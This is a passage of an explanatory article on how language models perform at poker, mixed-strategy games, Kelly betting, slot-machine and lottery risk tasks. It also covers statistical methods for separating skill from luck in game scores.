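|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
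| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 ± 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 7.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |
| Plays at random | −284.9 ± 15.1 |

The most useful comparison is a player who always folds. This player posts forced bets of half a big blind on one hand and a whole one on the next, or 75 big blinds per hundred hands, but loses less than that because the opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4, from 2023, lost twice as much as this player. Grok 4 did about as well as a player who never looked at their cards. The best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter as much as the player who always folds.

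Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard's program by 19.4 bb/100 in a 2022 match. GPT-5.3 did at least roughly as well against the same company's program, losing by 16 bb/100. Slumbot is a better comparison than strong professionals, who Provost and colleagues say win about 5 bb/100, because the professionals play against other people.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 considerably, reducing its losses by 40 bb/100. Increasing the amount of reasoning did not clearly help GPT-5.3, which lost 18.2 bb/100 at its "high" setting and 16.0 at "extra high", a difference smaller than either score's margin of error. The "high" run cost $288 and the "extra high" run cost $1,041.

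Newer models have improved a little further. In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 against the same program and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. GTO Wizard said on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* in June 2026 that no language model had yet won. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are near the top of Game Arena's chess ranking.

### What goes wrong at the table

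Provost and colleagues found from the models' explanations that the models sometimes misread their own cards. GPT-5.3 did so in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, or the reverse. This matters because two cards of the same suit make a flush more likely. GPT-4 made wilder errors. Once, when three of the five shared cards were fives, it concluded that the table showed five of a kind, which is impossible with one deck.

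Misreading probably explains only a small part of GPT-5.3's losses. The model lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands and misread about two of those hands, so each misreading would have to cost eight big blinds to account for the whole loss. Mistaking the suits of a starting hand should usually cost far less, since most such hands never make a flush. Provost and colleagues also think misreading explains only part of the gap.

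Their second finding is that the models seem to reason about one hand at a time, looking for the best action for the cards they hold without considering which other hands they might play the same way. For example, when GPT-5.3 was the big blind and its opponent raised, it raised again only with its very best cards and called with nearly everything else. The opponent could therefore infer from a second raise that GPT-5.3 had a very strong hand.

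*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found a similar leak in Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit occurs across everyone's hidden numbers. OpenAI's models based their bids so closely on their own hands that the next player could infer those hands from the bids. The models also generally treated other players' bids as honest.

Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable. That may well be true, but their benchmark cannot show it. As they acknowledge, GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so value mistakes lower a model's score but frequency mistakes do not. The improvement from −136 to −16 means that models make fewer or smaller value mistakes. Their frequencies could have become better or worse over the same period without affecting the score.

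The models also had little reason to mix their actions, because their only stated goal was to maximize expected value against a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. Against such an opponent, a player loses nothing by always making the same choice in a given situation, as long as no other choice has a higher expected value. A model that applied this reasoning correctly might look as unbalanced as GPT-5.3 did.

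A Hold'em player doesn't always need to randomize. There are 1,326 possible starting hands, so a player can get close to the right proportion of bluffs by always bluffing with some weak hands and never with others. Kuhn poker has only one card worth bluffing with, so the player has to randomize between bluffing and not bluffing when holding it. A fair test would measure how often a model bluffs across all the hands it could hold.

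Other scores are no better for detecting frequency mistakes. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,000 situations from before and after the first shared cards, and GPT-4 chose correctly in only 53.55 per cent of them. If the correct answer is the solver's most common action, though, a player who always takes that action gets full marks despite being easy to predict. Provost and colleagues raise a different objection, that its hand-picked situations do not cover everything that happens in a real match.

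Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) try to measure mixing in *Poker Arena* by recording how varied a model's actions are at each stage and in each seat. However, this measure does not distinguish a player who randomizes with the same hand from one who plays different hands differently. The Kuhn player who bets every king and never bluffs would score 0.92 bits of entropy out of a possible 1 on the first move, because kings turn up a third of the time. A player who always checks first would score zero, even though always checking first is part of the equilibrium in which α is 0.

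Measuring exploitability directly would avoid these problems, but in full Hold'em it would require knowing the model's action probabilities at a vast number of information sets. Li, Wang and Huang cite a figure of more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions for the game tree, and each probability would take many samples to estimate. Researchers have therefore studied mixing in much simpler games.

### Can models randomize?

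A player who mixes well has to work out the right probabilities and then act on them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two steps separately. The game for the first step has two players, Row and Column. Row tries to match Column's choice, and Column tries to avoid a match. This table gives Row's prize and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
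|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If k rises from 2 to 8, Top looks much more attractive to Row. But Row's equilibrium strategy is still to play Top half the time, because that makes Column indifferent, and Column's prizes have not changed. Column should instead adjust by playing Left only 1/k of the time. The same logic applies in Kuhn poker, where the payoffs of the player with the queen determine how often the other player should bluff.

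Foster tested six models with extended reasoning, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When k was 8, they played Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time. In a 2001 experiment with the same ratio of prizes, 96 per cent of the people played Top. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5.

The models often worked out the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of their answers, and in all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku (Haiku playing as Column), the model calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single choice. In one answer, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

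This is hard to call a mistake in a game played once. If Column plays the equilibrium strategy, both of Row's choices have the same expected value, and Column cannot learn Row's habits from a single move. But Foster points out that when many copies of a model reach the same conclusion, an opponent who has played against some of them can predict the rest.

In the second step, Foster removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. Claude Haiku and Gemini chose the more probable option every time, whether its probability was two thirds or 99 per cent. Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same thing a year earlier in *Failure to Mix*. They asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 per cent and "0" otherwise, and nearly every answer was "0".

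Although language models choose their words partly at random, a model that reasons first has usually reached its answer before it writes its last line, so little randomness remains in the final word. In Yang and Zhang's test, even the highest temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random as it increases) had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Letting the models see their earlier choices did not make the next ones random either. Foster had them make ten choices in a row at even odds. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, though ten fair coin flips split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Most of the models also kept switching between the options, so an opponent who saw the previous choice could usually predict the next one.

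Suppose a model plays first in Kuhn poker and follows the equilibrium in which it bluffs with a jack a third of the time (α = 1/3), except that it always takes the likelier action when it should mix. It then never bluffs with the jack, and after checking a queen it always calls a bet. Against an equilibrium opponent, it still loses an average of only 1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as a perfect player. Against an opponent who has learned this pattern and exploits it, the loss triples to 1/6.

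A random-number tool removes most of the error in the second step. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the models chose an option and how often they should have. The last column is for the game, where the models had to find the right probabilities themselves.

| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
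| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

Even perfect randomizing would show gaps of about 2 points in samples of this size, so Claude Haiku mixed almost as well as possible in both tasks. Gemini used the tool every time it received the probabilities, but in only 38 per cent of its game decisions when k was 8. It could carry out a mixed strategy but often did not use one in the game. Foster estimates that an opponent could still earn between 4 and 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. For Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

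*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separates the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomized more, especially when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium. Against a weak opponent, the stronger models stopped randomizing and exploited its patterns instead. This is good play, because randomizing protects a player only from opponents who can exploit predictable play.

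### ToolPoker: a model with a solver

Models that have trouble finding and playing an equilibrium could use a program that has already found one. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, after two other approaches fell short. They used three smaller games, Kuhn poker, Leduc Hold'em (with a six-card deck) and Limit Texas Hold'em (with fixed bet sizes).

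They first tested models without help and found three recurring reasoning faults. Models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out the odds. They also got basic facts wrong, as when GPT-4o chose to fold a king and a ten that had about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Sometimes they acted against their own conclusions. For example, a small Qwen model correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

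Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 5,000 examples in which a solver chose the action and another language model wrote a professional-sounding explanation. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using rewards derived from the solver. Finally, in a separate system called ToolPoker, they trained the model to send each hand to a solver and use the reply, which included the recommended action and the odds. The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games against a CFR-based program:

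| Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc Hold'em | Limit Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained with solver feedback | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker, with a solver during play | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Training alone taught the model to write like a professional poker player, but it still misjudged the cards. In Leduc Hold'em, another language model rated its use of poker theory at 1.93 out of 2, up from 0.95 before training, while its factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. This result comes from one small model, and a larger one might have learned more.

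ToolPoker nearly breaks even because it copies a solver's moves against an opponent that also plays a solver's strategy. Lin and colleagues attribute its remaining loss to occasional errors in calling the tool, though luck could easily account for three or five chips over 100 games. Because the poker skill comes from the solver and the model contributes the query and the explanation, the result provides little evidence about whether the model can reason about hidden cards.

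### Written strategies

Human players cannot consult a solver at the table either, but they can study its results beforehand. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) turned solver results into short written rules and gave them to models. They asked the models for the probability of each action instead of a single move, so the models did not have to randomize. Eight model setups were off by an average of 21 percentage points per action without a rule and 10 points with one. With a rule, the models also identified the solver's most common action 76 per cent of the time, up from 57 per cent.

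In one example, a model holding a ten and a nine favoured folding to a raise when the shared cards were an eight, a six and a five. The solver never folds there, because a seven would complete a straight. The rule compared this hand with a weaker one that should be folded, and GPT-5.5 then moved towards the solver's mix of calling and raising.

The models did have to understand the rules to use them. Raw numbers from the solver made their answers worse, with an average error of 26 points. But when the researchers' software picked other hands to compare with the current one, it had access to the solver's answer for the current hand, although it did not show that answer to the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a hint in the choice of hands. The improvement does not show that a model could choose the right rule by itself.

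PokerSkill, the system that Li, Wang and Huang built, does choose its rules during play without a solver. A conventional program reads the cards and the betting, works out what kind of hand the player has, and looks up the relevant advice in a library written by experienced players. It also limits how much the model can bet or call with each type of hand. The model then picks from the actions that remain. Li, Wang and Huang played at least 5,000 hands per system against GTO Wizard's program. In bb/100, with margins of one standard error:

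| Player | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| No language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

In the last row, the program follows the rules without a model and always takes the first action on its list. It loses exactly as much as GPT-5.5 does unaided. GPT-5.5 and the rules together lose less than half as much as either alone, so each contributes something the other lacks. GPT-5.5 with the rules loses 7.5 bb/100 less than the rules alone, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. For the two Claude models, the corresponding differences are 5.2 and 4.5 bb/100, and the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the model added anything to the rules.

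Even for GPT-5.5, the comparison may overstate the model's advantage. Li, Wang and Huang say that their program does not rank the actions on its list, so taking the first one is rather arbitrary. A slightly better rule for choosing an action might close some of the gap without a language model.

The subtitle of their paper says that models can play at expert level "without training or solvers", which is accurate during play. But the model still gets much of what solvers compute indirectly, because the library was written by people who had spent years studying solver results. It includes tables of how often to play each starting hand in twelve situations.

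It is also unclear which part of the help matters most. The program identifies the model's hand, which should prevent most misreadings, but it also supplies a strategy and rules out many bad actions. Giving the model only a correct description of its cards would show how much that part helps. The starting-hand tables also include frequencies, and models like those in Foster's experiment would probably turn "raise 60 per cent of the time" into "always raise". GTO Wizard's program would not exploit that, so PokerSkill's results cannot show whether the players it produces are any harder to exploit.

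## Do models handle risk well, or only estimate it?

Choosing well under risk takes more than knowing the odds. Suppose a player can take $8 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $20. The gamble is worth $10 on average, yet many people would take the $8. They may have misjudged the odds. They may value the outcomes differently from their dollar amounts, for example because they need $8 for the train home. Or they may dislike variance, the spread of results around the average, and accept $2 less on average to avoid it.

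A player who cares only about the average payoff is risk-neutral. A risk-averse player accepts a lower average for a more certain result, and a risk-seeking player accepts one for a wider spread. Economists often explain risk aversion by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less to the player than the one before, so a certain $8 can be worth more than a 50% chance of $20.

A test of "risk handling" can measure any of these things, depending on how it keeps score.

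### Poker with fresh stacks

Suppose both poker players start every hand with a fresh stack of 100 big blinds, and the score is the total number of chips won. A player has put in 5 big blinds when the opponent bets everything. The player can fold, or call with the other 95 to win the 105 already in the pot, and would win half the time. Compared with folding, calling gains on average:

1/2 × 105 − 1/2 × 95 = +5

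The player should call, even though calling loses the rest of the stack half the time. The stack is full again on the next hand, so the expected total over many hands is the sum of each hand's expected value, and variance doesn't affect the decision.

A model that folds here loses five big blinds on average, but the score does not show why. It may have estimated its chance of winning at 45 per cent, which would make calling seem to lose five big blinds, or it may have estimated the odds correctly and folded to avoid the risk. Scores in bb/100 therefore measure how well a model estimates and values its options, and caution lowers them just as a mistake does.

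Variance matters under other scoring rules. A player who loses everything misses later chances to profit if stacks carry over, and a player who is behind near the end should gamble if only first place counts. Singla and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but the strategy that wins the most chips may not be the one that finishes first most often.

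*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers increased the blinds, making each hand more expensive to enter. Most models then played fewer hands and raised less often before the first shared cards. This may reflect caution, or it may be a correct adjustment to stack size, since doubling the blinds is equivalent to halving everyone's stack and the best strategy depends on stack size. Comparing the models with a solver at each stack size would show how much of the change was good play.

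### Pig: points or victory?

In Pig, the dice game in which a 1 wipes out the turn's points, rolling again with a turn total of t changes the total on average by:

5/6 × 4 − 1/6 × t = (20 − t)/6

This reaches zero at 20 and keeps falling as t grows, so once a roll isn't worth making, no later roll in that turn is either. A player who wants the most points per turn should therefore stop at 20, a rule that *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games* (2018) also gives.

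In the full game, the first player to reach 100 wins. Suppose a player has 70 points and a turn total of 28, and the opponent has 99. Another roll loses 1.3 points on average. But if the player stops at 98, the opponent wins immediately with any roll except a 1, which leaves the player only a 1/7 chance of winning overall. A player who rolls again wins at least 5/6 of the time. A player with 90 points, however, should stop at a turn total of 10, since further points are worthless.

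A player's threshold can therefore rise or fall even if their attitude to variance stays the same. A tester who sees a model roll at 28 needs to know whether it was playing to score points or to win. The simplest control is to run the test once with each aim stated.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a player starts with $100 and can repeatedly bet any share of it at even money, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each time. Every dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the first loss leaves the player with nothing. The chance of winning ten such bets in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

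The Kelly rule instead maximizes the long-run growth rate. If the player stakes a share f, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is:

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. More generally, as Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, set out, a bet that wins with probability p and pays r dollars of profit per dollar staked calls for a share of (rp − (1 − p))/r. After 100 of the 60 per cent bets, the results are:

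| Share staked | Average bankroll | Median bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

A few enormous winners account for the high averages in the last two rows. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) notes that betting more than a critical share makes ruin certain in the long run, even though the odds favour the player. Here that share is about 39 per cent.

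The Kelly rule suits a player who cares about the growth of wealth, or equivalently about its logarithm, while a risk-neutral player should stake everything. In poker where stacks reset every hand, results add up instead of multiplying, so a loss does not shrink the next bet.

People often ignore the rule. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) reports an experiment in which 61 people bet on a coin they knew had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. The average stake was 15 per cent of the bettor's money, but 18 people bet everything on a single flip, some of them on tails.

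The Cambridge Gambling Task varies the odds by changing how many boxes are of each colour. The player sees the boxes, guesses which colour hides a token and stakes some of their points on the guess. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people bet more as the odds improved, while DeepSeek's model and one of OpenAI's staked about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds. This could mean that the models ignored the odds, but a risk-neutral player would also bet the maximum whenever the odds were favourable. Cutting the payout until some bets lose on average would distinguish these explanations, because a risk-neutral player would stake less on those bets.

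### A season of football bets

KellyBench tests staking when nobody supplies the odds. Grady and colleagues gave each model historical data and had it bet its way through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It could write prediction programs, and it had to place at least one bet, however small, on each matchday. The reward was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, which is what the Kelly rule maximizes. Each model played the season five times:

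| Model | Average return | Worst season |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% |

Grady and colleagues attribute these seemingly reckless losses mainly to poor predictions. All five models' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers' on the bets the models placed. Bad estimates can ruin a player who follows the Kelly rule exactly. Suppose an even-money bet wins half the time, but the player believes it wins 60 per cent of the time. Under the Kelly rule, the player would stake 20 per cent of their money on each bet, which would typically turn $100 into about $13 after 100 bets. Staking a quarter as much would leave about $88, which is one reason professional gamblers often bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

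Models also sometimes failed to carry out their plans. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but in 7 of the 25 seasons the model wrote code for it and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function, could not get its betting commands to work, and then accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match, so that bet is not evidence of its attitude to risk. By contrast, in one season GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and cut its bets to pennies, as the Kelly rule recommends.

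Giving the models accurate probabilities would remove the need to estimate them. If the models still bet too much, the problem would be how they sized their bets.

### Push-your-luck games

Caution can be hard to recognize in Ruby Risks, the PuzzlePlex game in which a player who asks for more rubies than a closed box holds gets nothing from it. Suppose the player knows that two boxes hold ten rubies in total, and every split is equally likely. The best first request is 5. If it fails, the second box must hold at least 6, so the player can safely take 6. If it succeeds, the best second request is 3, which works half the time. The player averages 6.27 rubies and never ends with fewer than 5.

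A first request of 4 earns an average of only 6.18 rubies, even with the best second request, and sometimes leaves the player with just 4. So although a small first request looks more cautious, it may be a miscalculation rather than a sign of risk aversion.

Long and colleagues had each model write 32 programs to play Ruby Risks, and ran each program 100 times at each difficulty level. They report one average for this game and two other stochastic puzzles combined, so their results can't show how the models approach risk. Asking a model to estimate each request's chance of success before making it would distinguish bad estimates from caution.

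Psychologists use similar games, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adapts two of them for language models. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing how many are loss cards. Each gain card earns points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money.

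In the balloon task, the number of pumps depends on both the player's estimate of the risk and their willingness to take it. If the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of the first 20 pumps, a risk-neutral player should stop after 10. A player who stops after 5 may be cautious, or may be risk-neutral but believe the balloon is equally likely to burst on any of the first 10. The card task avoids this problem by telling players the number of loss cards, although a model can still get the arithmetic wrong.

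### Slot machines

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six small or older models $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. Each dollar bet loses 10 cents on average, so a risk-neutral or risk-averse player should stop immediately. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt over 1,600 games with each type of bet:

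| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Model chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Larger bets make bankruptcy easier, so Lee and colleagues ran further tests on Llama. With a fixed bet of $70, it went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games. When it could choose a bet of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent, even though its average bet fell to $31. A preference for variance does not explain this well. The fixed bet offered more variance per round, yet Llama usually stopped after its first loss in those games, whereas it always bet again when it could choose the amount.

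Not knowing the odds also explains little of the bankruptcy rate. Some prompts stated both the win rate and the payout. Their bankruptcy rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points lower than that of other prompts with the same number of added instructions.

Telling the models that the game loses money on average, and that stopping maximizes expected value, had a much larger effect. When models could choose bets of up to $70, this instruction reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini, from 15 to 0 for Gemma and from 82 to 47 for Llama. Many of the losses therefore seem to come from models failing to draw the right conclusion from known odds. But the instruction also hints at what the tester wants, so a cleaner control would state the expected loss without mentioning stopping.

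The models may also have been imitating gamblers. Lee and colleagues tested one form of imitation by adding a sample game to the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. The escalating example clearly raised bankruptcies only for Gemini, from 21 to 52 per cent, and only when it could choose its bets. So most of the models did not simply copy the example, but they could still have been copying gambling stories from their training data. The prompt described a casino and counted consecutive losses. Running the same game with neutral wording would test whether the setting matters.

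Another experiment isolates variance better. The models chose between stopping and three gambles that lost money on average, and the most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss. Without a prompt to set a goal, Gemini chose the most variable gamble 88 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 1.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the models have different preferences, but the most variable gamble was always last on the menu for these two models, so Gemini may have favoured the last option. Shuffling the menu would show whether it did.

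Asking the models to set themselves a target raised the bankruptcy rate in this experiment from about 19 to 36 per cent. Lee and colleagues treat this as a shift in risk preference, but as in Pig, a new aim can justify bolder play. When a game loses money on average, repeated small bets tend to reduce the balance, and a few large bets often give the best chance of reaching a distant target. This doesn't fully justify the models' play, because they also raised their targets partway through about a quarter to a third of games.

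### Lotteries, surveys and advice

Economists usually measure risk preferences by offering people a choice between a lottery and a guaranteed payment. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tried this with 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. With prizes of $10, many models took whichever option had the higher expected value, so these lotteries mostly tested arithmetic. Differences in preference appeared only when prizes were at least $1,000.

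One problem offered a choice between a certain $30,000 and a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 recommended the lottery, while Claude Opus 5 preferred the certain payment because the gamble happens only once. Claude's answer was not a miscalculation, because the lottery is worth only about $2,700 to someone with $50,000 who values the logarithm of their wealth, as in the Kelly rule.

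Fish and colleagues also gave the models a psychological survey, with questions about activities such as skydiving, and asked them for advice on real people's dilemmas. Survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. For each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale, models recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. Most Anthropic models were fairly bold on the survey and cautious with money, so a single "risk preference" would describe them badly.

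A model's survey answers can express a preference even though the model has never been skydiving and is presumably imitating human writing. If a model learned a bold character from human text and shows it consistently, that character can predict its advice. Fish and colleagues also checked whether models were adapting to the person asking, and found no detectable effect of the person's own survey score.

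A choice that changes when the options are reordered is poor evidence of a preference, so consistency across wordings is an important control. In the same study, the link between survey and advice held under two rewordings of the prompts, but it disappeared for written advice when models used the least reasoning. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide among 20 models. Reasoning models stayed close to expected-value play regardless of the order of the options or whether the prompt described gains or losses. Conversational models changed their choices when either the order or the description changed.

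*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two older OpenAI models made more risk-averse lottery choices than people did, and that the results differed between English and Chinese. However, the models were asked to simulate survey respondents, so the results measure how well they imitate people rather than what they would choose themselves.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates estimates of risk from attitudes toward it more directly. Six models and 100 people steered a drone, assessed patients and invested money. In each task, they first rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. Comparing choices made at the same danger rating removes much of the effect of misjudging the situation. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok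 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

This is stronger evidence of a stable attitude than a game score, but it relies on the models' own ratings, and the same number may not mean the same thing for two models. A game with known odds would help, because a tester could compare a model's stated chance of losing with the true one before looking at its choice.

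## How can luck be separated from skill in the score?

A completed Sudoku grid is either right or wrong, but a poker result is much weaker evidence of whether the decision behind it was good. In the earlier example, calling 95 big blinds to win 105 with an even chance of winning is correct because it gains 5 on average, yet it loses 95 half the time.

The standard deviation, σ, measures how far single results typically fall from the average. Here each result is 100 big blinds away from the average of +5, so σ is 100. The average of n independent results has a standard error of σ/√n, and about 95 per cent of the time it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. To tell a true gain of δ from zero, a tester therefore needs roughly this many results:

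n ≈ (1.96σ/δ)²

For the call, that is (196/5)², or about 1,500 repetitions. Even with that many, the tester would miss the gain about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain requires about 3,000 repetitions.

### How many hands?

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) had a program play a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against itself, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of the result was about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. A strong professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands is 0.05 big blinds per hand, so confirming it takes (1.96 × 13/0.05)², or about 260,000 hands. Confirming an edge of 16 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 25,000.

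These figures fit at least one real match. Claudico, a poker program, lost to four professionals by just over 9 bb/100 across 80,000 hands, a result Burch and colleagues describe as only borderline statistically significant. The formula gives almost exactly 80,000 hands for an edge of 9 bb/100.

### The PokerBattle.ai tournament

In 2025, nine language models played poker against each other for five days at PokerBattle.ai. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with $33,641, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports 3,799 hands for each model and matching final bankrolls, though both accounts probably copied their figures from the organizer's leaderboard. The big blind was $20, so o3's lead of $3,050 was 152.5 big blinds, or 4.0 big blinds per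 100 hands.

With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, each model's win rate has a standard error of about 21 bb/100 after 3,799 hands. The gap between two independent win rates has a standard error √2 times as large, about 30 bb/100. The gap is therefore 4 ± 58 bb/100, and two equally good players would finish at least $3,050 apart about 89 per cent of the time. (The two results are not quite independent, because one player's winnings come from the others, but this makes the uncertainty slightly larger.)

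The standard deviation of 13 comes from two-player poker, but van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that these tables had nine seats. Players fold more often at a full table, so the true standard deviation was probably smaller. But it would have to be below 0.9 big blinds a hand for the gap between first and second place to be significant. In one hand, Gemini put in 500 big blinds, or $10,000, with a pair of queens against o3's aces, which is more than three times that gap.

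Based on the two-player figure, confirming a gap of 4 big blinds per 100 hands would take about 800,000 hands per model, or almost three years at the tournament's pace.

There is slightly better evidence that o3 was a winning player in this group. Its profit was 48 ± 41 bb/100, a range that excludes zero. But o3 was singled out because it came first, and among nine equally skilled players, the chance of at least one doing this well would be roughly one in ten. Meta's Llama 4 also lost its whole $100,000, about as much as the top three models won between them, so the ranking partly reflects which models won Llama's money. TechRadar attributes o3's win to consistent play, which the result alone cannot establish. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player whose analysis van der Hoeven describes, considered 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions about poker strength but enough to see patterns in how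 the models played.

### Duplicate deals

One method is to play every deal twice, swapping the players' places so that each gets the other's cards. Softmax does this in its OS Poker contest by using the same shuffled deck for two hands and moving the players halfway around the table for the second. Gamelab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* describes the same method for gin rummy.

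Two matches between human professionals and Polaris, a University of Alberta program, show how much playing each deal from both sides can reduce the effect of luck. *The Second Man-Machine* reports a session in which Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while IJay Palansky, who had the opposite side of the same deals, lost $307,500. Either result alone would suggest a huge difference in skill, but the humans' combined loss was $56,000.

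Duplicate deals do not remove all the luck. In the earlier match, the humans finished $395 ahead after 3,990 duplicated hands of limit poker, but the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference.

Game Arena also plays its poker matches in mirrored pairs with the same random seed, the number that determines the shuffles. Plomecka and colleagues found that taking the pairing into account narrowed the poker intervals to 0.90 times their original width, about as much as playing 23 per cent more matches would (1/0.90² is 1.23). The gain is probably small because only the cards repeat. Once a player bets differently, the pot and the opponent's later choices change.

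In the ten-player games in Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), different models received the same pair of aces in the same seat, with the same final shared cards, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a win of 467. Skill explains some of that spread, but so do differences in the opponents' actions and in the stacks carried over from earlier hands. Vals AI used ten seeds with ten seating arrangements each because a model could finish first in one seating and go out early in another.

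### Fixed opponents and graded decisions

A fixed opponent makes scores easier to compare. At PokerBattle.ai, a model's profit depended on how well it exploited Llama, but every model in GTO Wizard's benchmark plays the same program. A fixed opponent also requires fewer matches, since pairing 39 models with each other takes 741 matches, while playing each against one program takes 39. The cards are just as random, however, and the score measures performance against only one style of play.

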